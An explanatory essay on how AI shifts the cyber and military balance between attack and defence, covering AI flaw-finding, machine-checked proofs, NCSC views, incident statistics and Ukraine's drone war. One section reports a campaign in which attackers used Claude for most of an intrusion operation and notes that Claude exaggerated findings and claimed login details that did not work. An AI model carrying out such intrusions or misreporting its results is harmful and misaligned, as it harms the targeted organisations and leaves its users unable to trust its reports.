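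AI also writes software, which affects both sides of this balance. More code means more places for flaws, even if each line is no worse than a person's. But developers can search new code with a good AI model before they release it, so attackers never get a chance to exploit the flaws this catches. The theoretical model omits this head start, so in this respect it is too pessimistic about defence. The head start does not help with the enormous amount of old code already in use.

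### How often both sides find the same flaw

Searching for flaws may also be a poor use of defenders' effort if attackers rarely find the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender discovers a flaw, attackers probably haven't found it and may never find it. Fixing it therefore takes almost nothing away from attackers, and if both sides search harder, the attackers gain. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, gave this some support, estimating that outsiders find only about 6% of the flaws in a private stockpile within a year.

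When effort is low, the Garfinkel and Dafoe model supports Rescorla's argument. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, they will have an average of 0.1 in common, leaving the attacker with 9.9 that the defender missed. But if each side finds 900, they will have an average of 810 in common, leaving the attacker with only 90. Rescorla's argument was about the limited searches of his time, and it gets weaker as searches become more thorough.

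It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that two sides using automated tools might find more of the same flaws than two sides relying on people, and calculated that this would favour the defender. In the ten-flaw example with an effort of 5, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days if the sides search independently, but none if both find the same five flaws.

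There are some signs that different defenders find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. That is few compared with the thousands of flaws reported, although most entries in the ledger are still secret. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE, another company that searches for flaws with AI, found and fixed it well before Anthropic reported it. In November Anthropic lowered its totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated its own earlier findings. These examples don't show how often attackers and defenders find the same flaw, because attackers don't publish their lists.

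The overlap between two searches can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws, and ten of them are the same, the program probably has about 1,000 in total. But if both searches use similar models, they will find more of the same flaws than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too low. A developer who runs the same model twice and finds nothing new has learned little about what a different model would find.

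When attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit only if they act quickly. An attacker who runs the same model on the same day as the developer will find the same flaw and can use it until the developer fixes it. The overlap also helps little if the attacker has a better model, which might find everything the defender found and more. If thousands of people can run the same search, defenders can no longer argue, as Rescorla could, that a slow fix does little harm because nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

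### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

A search for flaws can't show that none are left, however long it goes on. *Formal verification* can rule out a specified kind of flaw by proving mathematically that a program behaves in a certain way on every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

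Verification used to take far too much work to be practical for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, took about three person-years to verify, and the core of an operating system called seL4 took about 20.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this work as a response to AI that can easily find and exploit flaws. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library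 has small test programs that pass it these inputs, and Claude had to prove that the test programs could never fail.

According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the proofs establish that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program finishes normally, makes no memory errors, and passes all the checks its programmers wrote into it. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Some test programs also compress data, decompress it and check that it is unchanged, and for these the proof shows that the data comes back unchanged for every such input.

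A proof that code is free of a certain kind of flaw can't succeed while the code still contains one. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, according to *Pre-QED*, but people hardly need to review it because a proof checker does.

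In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof reduces N, the number of flaws to find, whereas searching raises D. If seven of ten flaws are memory errors and a proof rules those out, an attacker can find at most three, however good the search. That proportion roughly matches the main list of published flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, where about seven in ten of the 95 or so entries are memory errors, though the share may be high because Claude is better at finding errors that cause crashes.

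EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to those 239 entry points, which is narrower than "123 verified libraries" might suggest. A library may have functions that no test program uses, and another program may call the tested functions in ways the testers never thought of. *Pre-QED* makes a related criticism, that programs written for fuzzing may be badly suited to describing the conditions a proof should cover.

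The proofs are also only as reliable as the mathematical model of a computer they use. That model describes programs that do one thing at a time on Linux with a RISC-V processor, whereas most servers and laptops have other processors. The limit to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published on 30 October, presents a machine-checked proof that covers an entire program on x86, the type of processor used in most PCs. Leip's team used AI models guided by human experts and aims to build a method it can reuse on other x86 programs.

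Someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right assumptions and writing the specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. They work for a company that sells such services, but the point is hard to dispute, since a checker can't verify that the property it confirms is the one people wanted. Using existing tests as specifications, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids most of this work but gives a weaker guarantee.

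In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used a more laborious method to verify parts of a library that decompresses files. AI agents wrote the proofs, across 1,595 sessions for one function, while people controlled the specifications and approved any changes to them. The proofs cover some of what the code is supposed to compute as well as its use of memory. This method requires much more human attention, which would make it hard to extend to hundreds of libraries.

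A program can also be insecure without crashing. One of the most serious flaws Mythos found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website, making a fake bank site look genuine. Software with such a flaw accepts the forged certificate and keeps running normally, so a proof that it never crashes would not rule the flaw out.

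Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) deals with logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Automated tools rarely notice them because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Proving that a program has no such bugs would require someone to write the rules down first, so for now defenders have to look for the bugs one at a time, as attackers do.

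## Defending computer networks in use

Many organisations are slow to install fixes for software flaws, because any change to a working system can break it. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that difficulties like this will let attackers benefit from AI sooner than defenders. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps British organisations protect their computers. Chismon opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

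### Why attackers can automate sooner

Unsupervised AI agents work best when they can tell whether each attempt succeeded. Attackers usually get this feedback because they either get into a system or don't, so an agent can adjust and retry after each failure without supervision. Defenders often lack it. If a company tightens its security and nothing bad happens for a month, the change may have worked, or there may have been no attacks.

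Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker often loses little when an attack fails, but defenders work on systems that staff and customers are using. Martin reports examples from Chismon, including an update that cuts off remote access and a security rule that stops part of the business from working. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* cites a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights, which is more disruption than most attacks cause.

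If an attacker's agent succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. A defender's agent that is right 99 times out of a hundred will make about five mistakes in 500 actions, and any of them could take down something the company needs. A defender may therefore be unwilling to use an agent that is far more reliable than one an attacker would find useful. For this reason, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which limits defenders to human speed.

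Defenders also need money and permission. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, the technology consultant Heaton (2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples: defenders have to get the budget to replace an old server, a time when a system can go offline for updates, and approval for a change when nobody is certain what it might break. A company has to pay for many things besides security, while attacking is an attacker's whole job.

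Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict, including that defence requires reliability and involves more bureaucracy. AI makes these old problems matter more by speeding up everything else. If a fix takes one day to write and 30 days to approve and install, an AI system that writes it instantly shortens the process by only 3%. An attacker whose work is all technical could use AI to speed up every part of it.

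Chismon overstates the contrast in places. Attackers need to avoid detection, and they usually can't see the defender's alarms, so an attacking agent may not know that defenders have noticed it. Some defensive tasks do have a clear signal of success, such as checking whether a fix stops a known attack and leaves the program's other tests passing. AI should help defenders with these tasks sooner than with others.

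In its own annual review, published in November, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the agency reasons that defenders own or run the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. It adds that they will need investment and clear direction to use this advantage. Both views can be correct if Chismon is right about the next few years and the review is right about later years. Golden Gate Institute similarly thinks rapid change favours attackers until conditions settle, though it warns that conditions may not settle.

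### Attacks carried out with AI

The best-known attack of this kind is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the affected organisations.

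Claude also made mistakes, exaggerating its findings, claiming to have login details that did not work, and presenting public information as secret discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is another limit on Chismon's argument, since a clear signal of success helps only if the agent reports it accurately.

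Several sceptical outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical evidence that other defenders would need to check its account or look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to comply so readily when models often refuse other users' requests or give misleading answers. Others noted that the group relied on existing tools. The figure of 80% to 90% is the AI's share of the work, and the rest may have included the most important decisions.

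In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a less sophisticated case. A Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently after money, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon judged that the attackers had limited skill and that AI had let them work on a scale that would once have taken a larger team. But AI had not made them much better at attacking well-defended networks, which they mostly abandoned for easier ones.

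The same month, the company Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer records, from Mexican government agencies. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in.

These cases may make AI attacks seem more common than they are. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, says that AI-run attacks are still extremely rare, and that every one makes headlines while ordinary attacks go unreported. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025 the press spent weeks on "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

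He also argues that criminals have cheaper options. They can rent ready-made criminal services, and simple programs have run fast attacks for decades. In 2003 a program called SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

Hutchins bases his estimate of the cost of an AI attack on a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to take over a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. He puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several people for that.

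This is a good reason to doubt that criminals had already switched to AI, but weak evidence of what they will do next. Even $42,000 is far less than a successful attack on a large company can bring in. Anyone with access to a model can run more copies of it without the risks of recruiting accomplices. The model's success rate was also still rising when the test reached its spending limit, and newer models are more capable. In December 2026 the NCSC published a new warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

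### Incidents and losses

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI would transform both attack and defence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." By early November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the record number of fixes.

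British figures are consistent with this. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the figures for the year to 31 August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* covers the year before.

| Year to 31 August | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks received by the NCSC | 1,957 | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed its support | 430 | 429 | 337 |
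| Nationally significant incidents | 89 | 204 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% in the latest year, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. The fall is so large that a change in how the agency classifies incidents may explain part of it, and counts of rare events vary a lot. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with a wave of serious AI attacks on Britain before September 2026.

More recent figures from New Zealand are less reassuring. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) reports that the country's National Cyber Security Centre had its busiest quarter in two years from July to September 2026, and that reported losses rose significantly. NCSC NZ's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) records three "highly significant" incidents from January to March, the first since 2021–22. This could be the start of the expected rise, but it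 could also be ordinary variation, since New Zealand is small and had an equally busy quarter two years earlier, before the most capable models.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm, because one very large attack hardly changes the count but adds noticeably to the losses. British government research estimates that malicious computer activity costs organisations £14.7 billion a year. A single attack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover about £196 million directly and, according to the NCSC, contributed to Britain's weak economic growth that quarter.

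Attackers are getting faster. CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the average time criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to another part of the network. It fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. Hutchins points out that it was already falling before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. However, the largest proportional fall, about 40%, was in 2025, as one would expect if AI had begun to help.

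The time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw has also shrunk. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023. An organisation that takes 30 days to install fixes would usually have been ahead of attackers in 2018, but about 25 days behind them by 2023. These averages cover only flaws that someone attacked, a small share of the total. As with breakout time, most of this change happened too early for AI to be the main cause.

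### Why attacks have not kept pace with fixes

Attackers may need more time. The NCSC's reporting year ended less than five months after Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with selected defenders. In its forecast for the years to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would soon get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups adapted commercial and open models. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, now sees a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The agency also thinks it highly likely that criminals or states will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Delay is a plausible explanation, but it could account for nearly any quiet period, and it will become less convincing if 2027 is quiet too.

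Victims may also fail to notice attacks, or hide them for commercial reasons. This was equally true before 2026, so it explains why the counts are low but not why they haven't risen. Under-reporting could hide a surge only if victims now report a smaller share of attacks, or if AI makes attacks harder to detect. Ransomware is difficult to hide because it stops the victim's work, and the criminals often publish the names of victims who refuse to pay.

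A third possibility is that the difficulty of breaking in never limited most attackers. Golden Gate Institute describes an attack as a series of steps, from choosing a victim to laundering the money, and points out that automating an easy step changes little. Suppose a gang spends two days breaking into each company and eight days stealing data, negotiating and moving the money. If AI makes the break-in instant, the gang can attack only 25% more companies. If AI also halves the time for everything else, the gang can attack two and a half times as many companies as before.

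The need to make money limits criminal hackers. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024 as more victims refused to pay. A gang that can break into twice as many companies gains little if each is half as likely to pay. The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals, so criminals will presumably keep avoiding unprofitable attacks.

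The British evidence supports this explanation. Most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen login details or deception, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. State-backed attackers often exploited flaws that already had a fix. AI models that broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026 also mostly used basic methods. Attackers who can get in by such familiar methods have little need for new flaws. Hutchins similarly thinks criminals have neglected automation because they already succeed often enough by hand.

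Some attackers hold back because they fear being caught. More attempts give defenders more chances to notice an attack and warn others, and using a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) risks revealing it. A ransomware gang once apologised after a partner attacked a children's hospital, presumably because it feared the police response. States may also hold back because their own networks are vulnerable. But AI gives stronger tools to people with less to lose, and when flaws are fixed faster, attackers who hoard them have a reason to use them sooner.

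Better defence must also account for some of the gap. In December 2025 an attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russian intelligence, could have cut power to 500,000 people but did not. Organisations that installed the record number of fixes removed many flaws before anyone exploited them. Chismon's argument implies that it is difficult to say how many attacks this prevented, because attacks that never happen can't be counted.

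Of these explanations, limits elsewhere in the attack, probably combined with delay, have the most direct support, but they offer only temporary reassurance. Golden Gate Institute expects a large effect once AI can handle all the slow steps of an attack together, and the 2025 espionage campaign was an early attempt at that. Lohn identifies 44 ways in which AI may change computer conflict. He reaches no overall verdict, concluding that AI will strengthen some of each side's advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

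### Cyber Shield

Britain is planning a national programme called Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to find weaknesses, detect intruders and eventually repair systems without waiting for a person. The National Cyber Security Centre presented the plan in July 2026, as reported in The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. "Red" agents would probe a network as an attacker would, while "blue" agents would defend it. Network owners would keep control of both, and the agents would share what they learned.

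The plan has six parts at different stages. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC admits that some parts need significant research progress. It gave no timetable in July. By November the government had allocated £60 million to a first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats, and private companies and open-source developers will build the agents.

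Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise intelligence for human analysts, and judging each task by its reach, impact, importance and predictability, and by how easily someone could reverse a mistake. Blocking a website by mistake is usually easy to undo, but a bad repair to a hospital's records system may not be. The NCSC has tested AI on the government's own networks in a trial called Project DROMOS, which found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

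Security specialists quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* mostly welcomed the plan but doubted that organisations could use it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old equipment and slow updating would prevent defence from running at machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle to pay for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the weaknesses the agents found. His concern is reasonable, since open-source maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to fix.

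Hutchins's figures show why faster detection alone may achieve little. If an intruder takes 29 minutes to spread and the company takes 30 minutes after an alert to shut the intruder out, the intruder spreads first, even if AI raises the alert instantly. In many organisations, he says, the people who spot an attack can't act on it themselves, and getting others to respond can take days. He would rather limit in advance how far an intruder can get, which works however fast the intruder moves and doesn't require AI.

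The programme's first £60 million would pay for itself if it prevented 0.4% of one year's £14.7 billion in losses, not counting what each organisation would have to spend to take part. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said the organisations attackers get into today are mostly failing at basics such as strong passwords and proper monitoring. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agreed that basic weaknesses matter, but said defenders can't wait for AI attacks to mature before they adapt.

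Improving basic security depends largely on who pays for it. Horne says the country has "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades by delaying upgrades and running equipment its makers no longer support. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry already knows how to build secure products but has too little commercial incentive to do it. The government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that result from insecure products.

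## War deaths, drones and the claim that the balance rarely changes

In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that new technology rarely shifts the balance between attack and defence very far. He thinks anyone who expects AI to upset that balance has to explain why AI differs from the many inventions that did not.

### The case for stability

His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. Roughly the same share of humanity died in war around 1640, when armies relied on horses and swords, as around 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. Technology improved fairly steadily over those centuries while the death rate rose and fell, so he doubts that technology explains much of the variation.

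The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and a terrorist's phone now holds more computing power than IBM had produced by then. Yet viruses and ransomware have never endangered a large part of the online economy. US military spending on computer security grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with growth in the economy and in its online share. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

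The sequencing figures are the weakest evidence of the three. Sequencing reads DNA but does not make it, so it helps health officials identify an outbreak at least as much as it helps anyone cause one. Most of the fall in price also happened while sequencing was far too expensive for a small group, and a lower price doesn't help a terrorist who still can't afford the tool.

Tabarrok argues that every attacker must also defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need to secure their own computers. A technology that makes invasion easier therefore also makes the invader easier to attack, so the balance of power may hardly change. He expects AI to transform society as the industrial revolution did, but not to let small terrorist groups destroy whole countries.

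A related argument is that defenders adapt. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away, but bodyguards adopted armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any protection that cost less than the carrier. The cost of the cheapest remedy therefore limits how much harm a new weapon can do, if a remedy exists and is in place before the attack.

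### What war deaths measure

The graph's vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the death rate by ten. The line mostly moves between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which for today's population of eight billion would mean between 80,000 and 8 million deaths a year. One of Tabarrok's readers remarked that a ten-thousand-fold jump in pandemic deaths would be a disaster even if the rate later returned to normal. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is the death of 15% of humanity. That is 150 times the upper end of the graph's usual range, so the graph provides little evidence about events of that size.

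Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, objects that deaths do not measure how easy it is to attack. A strong defence can raise the death toll by making wars last longer. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire made advancing very hard, and millions died. Deaths also depend on how many people governments will sacrifice before they give up. Since 1945 it has been easier than ever to destroy a city and nearly impossible to protect one from a large nuclear attack, but fear of retaliation has helped keep war deaths well below their peaks in the world wars.

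Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a theoretical reason to expect no simple relationship between the offence-defence balance and war deaths. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small and to do relatively little damage. States fare worst in between, where they need large armies to deter each other and any war is long and destructive. A shift towards offence could therefore raise or lower deaths, depending on the starting point. This result applies to states that can deter each other, so it is not a reason to welcome weapons that make terrorism easier.

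O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%. Conquest may have become easier over the very long run, although better roads, writing and administration also let states govern larger areas.

He also argued at first that the worst wars had become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterwards. He moved away from this argument after a commenter pointed out that a few extreme events can easily look like a trend by chance.

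Losses can also stay low because people avoid building what they cannot defend. During the Second World War, teams of codebreakers could read messages encrypted with the German Enigma machine. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, also lets strangers communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a key, and online shopping and banking depend on it. Without it, much less of the economy would have moved online, and hackers might still have damaged only a small share of what was there. So the balance in this field shifted greatly towards defence, without any obvious effect on the share of the online economy that attackers damaged. This counts against the claim that the balance rarely changes, but it is encouraging about what defenders can achieve. Loss figures also omit one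 harm that a dangerous technology does, which is to deter people from building things they could not defend.

Historical records also come only from societies that survived to keep them. If an attack had ended civilisation in 1700, the graph would not exist. Six centuries without such an attack are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear. This problem hardly affects the evidence about smaller attacks, because they leave survivors who can record them.

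### Attackers with nothing to protect

Tabarrok's explanation works best for states, but even there it proves less than he suggests. If two countries both acquire weapons that neither can stop, the balance of power may stay the same while each country becomes far easier to destroy.

Tabarrok's reason also applies to some private groups. Aum Shinrikyo had buildings, money and leaders to protect, and it dismantled its weapons plants when it expected a police raid. Ransomware gangs have to hide their identities and their earnings. But a lone attacker who expects to die has almost nothing to defend, so a technology that makes attacks easier helps that person without making them more vulnerable. The same is true of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves. The argument about widely available AI is mostly about these attackers,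 and Tabarrok's reason does not cover them. There have been few biological attacks, which is some evidence that such people are rare or incompetent, but AI could make the incompetent ones more capable.

O'Keefe raises the same problem about AI systems. People need air, food and water, but an AI system might not. If it made the atmosphere unbreathable, people would have to spend vast sums on sealed habitats to survive, while the AI system might need no protection. For now this is far-fetched, because AI still depends on people to run power stations and repair computers.

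He adds that a temporary advantage may be enough. Many states have used one to conquer or wipe out others, and the victims gained nothing if the balance later recovered. An attacker who expects the advantage to be brief also has a reason to strike quickly. The important questions are therefore how long defenders take to adapt and how much harm happens in the meantime. Drones are a recent test case.

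### The 2018 forecast and Russia's bombers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that attack would gain an advantage over defence in the physical world in the near term, mainly outside heavily guarded places such as airports and military bases. The owners of those places can afford radar and other protection, but crowded public places usually have none. According to the report, it would be hard to find defences that don't cost far more than the attacks they stop.

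The exception for military bases did not hold. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several bomber bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and done about $7 billion of damage, while US officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and 10 destroyed. Even at $5,000 each, a high estimate, the drones would have cost less than $600,000 in total. A tenth of the damage Ukraine reported would still be more than a thousand times that amount. Russia no longer makes the main types of bomber it lost, so it cannot simply replace them.

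The operation required much more than the drones, however. Ukraine said it took more than 18 months to plan, and it needed a state intelligence service working inside enemy territory. The attack is good evidence that cheap weapons can destroy very expensive targets, but not that a few amateurs could have done the same. It also shows a weakness in the argument from adaptation. Shelters for the aircraft would have cost far less than the bombers, but Russia had not built enough in time.

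### Attack drones and interceptors

Most of the drones Russia has sent against Ukrainian cities have been Shaheds, propeller-driven aircraft of Iranian design that explode when they reach their target. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, covers attacks from September 2022 to December 2024 and puts the price of a Shahed at about $35,000. Fewer than one in ten hit its target, so each hit cost Russia about $350,000. The most cost-effective Russian missile, which got through about 95% of the time, cost around $1 million per hit. The missile carries 20 times as much explosive by weight, so each pound delivered costs about a seventh as much, but a Shahed does enough damage for many targets.

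The defender's costs depend heavily on the weapon. Air Force Times (2026) gives these prices.

| Defensive weapon | Price per shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | Over $3 million | About 86 times as much |
| NASAMS missile | Just over $1 million | About 29 times as much |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 to $5,000 | About a twelfth to a seventh |

Ukraine never relied mainly on Patriots to defend itself, so the Patriot figure doesn't prove that drones favour the attacker, though it is often taken as proof. CSIS notes that Ukraine also used heavy machine guns and electronic interference, which are much cheaper. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, argues that an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. A $3 million missile is a bargain if it saves a power station. This holds for a single shot, but a defender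 who uses scarce missiles on cheap drones may have none left for more dangerous weapons.

Interceptor drones largely solved this problem for ordinary Shaheds. A pilot on the ground steers one into the attacking drone or detonates it nearby. In February 2026, Ukrainian interceptors flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed more than 1,500 drones of various types. Even if every mission used up an interceptor, each drone destroyed would have cost Ukraine about $13,000 to $21,000, well below the price of a Shahed. This estimate excludes radar and crews. Some of the targets were also cheap decoys, which made up about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks.

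Cheap interceptors closed the gap against the original Shahed drones, but only after about three and a half years of attacks. Russia began using Shaheds in the autumn of 2022. *Affordable and efficient* (Vakulina, 2026) reports that Ukraine started work on interceptor drones in 2024 and had them in wide use by the autumn of 2025. Ukraine made 100,000 of them that year. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) judges from weekly launches and interceptions that Ukraine had gained the upper hand by late spring 2026. By December, Ukraine was shooting down 95% to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi.

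AI played only a small part in this. A Ukrainian drone commander told Air Force Times that pilots mostly fly interceptors by hand because the AI features sometimes fail. The 2018 report warned that autonomous drones would let one person do much more damage. The war has not yet tested that warning or the forecast about ordinary public places. Ukraine could adapt because the whole country was at war and its army was receiving more than 1,500 interceptors a day, while a city at peace would probably have none ready for a surprise attack.

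### Faster drones

Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which are harder to intercept. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues say Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate them, and the gap between drones launched and drones shot down widened again. In *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, Vivdych (2026) describes the new models as a threat to the cheap part of Ukraine's air defence, which keeps the rest affordable.

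The table combines several sets of official Ukrainian figures. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the September figures, which seem to cover about the first 26 days of the month. The October row comes from *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026), which gives the total for all Shahed types and the interception rate for each, so the number of jets is an estimate. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) covers late November.

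| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per week | Share shot down | Not shot down per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | About 730 | 55% | About 330 |
| October | About 890 | 66% | About 300 |
| Late November | About 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

Ukraine's defences improved quickly, and the share of Russian jets that got past them almost halved between September and late November. But Russia was launching about 50% more jets a week by then, so the number that got through fell by less than a quarter. Without the improvement, about 500 a week would have got through. Both sides of a war have reasons to distort such numbers, and some drones that get past the defences still miss their targets.

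Drapatyi said that by 6 December Ukraine was shooting down at least 80% of the jet drones, but he called even the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation". F-16 fighters made 40% of the interceptions but were short of missiles. Civilian deaths in October were 95% higher than a year earlier, and 2026 has been the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022. Fenbert attributes this to ballistic missiles as well as jet drones.

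Ukraine's defenses have not yet caught up with jet drones, and stopping them can be expensive. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, reports that shooting one down costs anywhere from $2,000 with an interceptor drone to $4 million with the most expensive missiles. New interceptors are fast enough to catch jet drones, but in October Ukraine still had to refine and mass-produce them.

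However, interceptors have made attacks more expensive for Russia. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) says the new drones lack the old ones' main advantage, their low price. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said captured documents showed that Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), according to Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026). This fits Tabarrok's view that neither side keeps an advantage for long. But thousands of people died in the past four years, which would appear as a small wobble on his graph.

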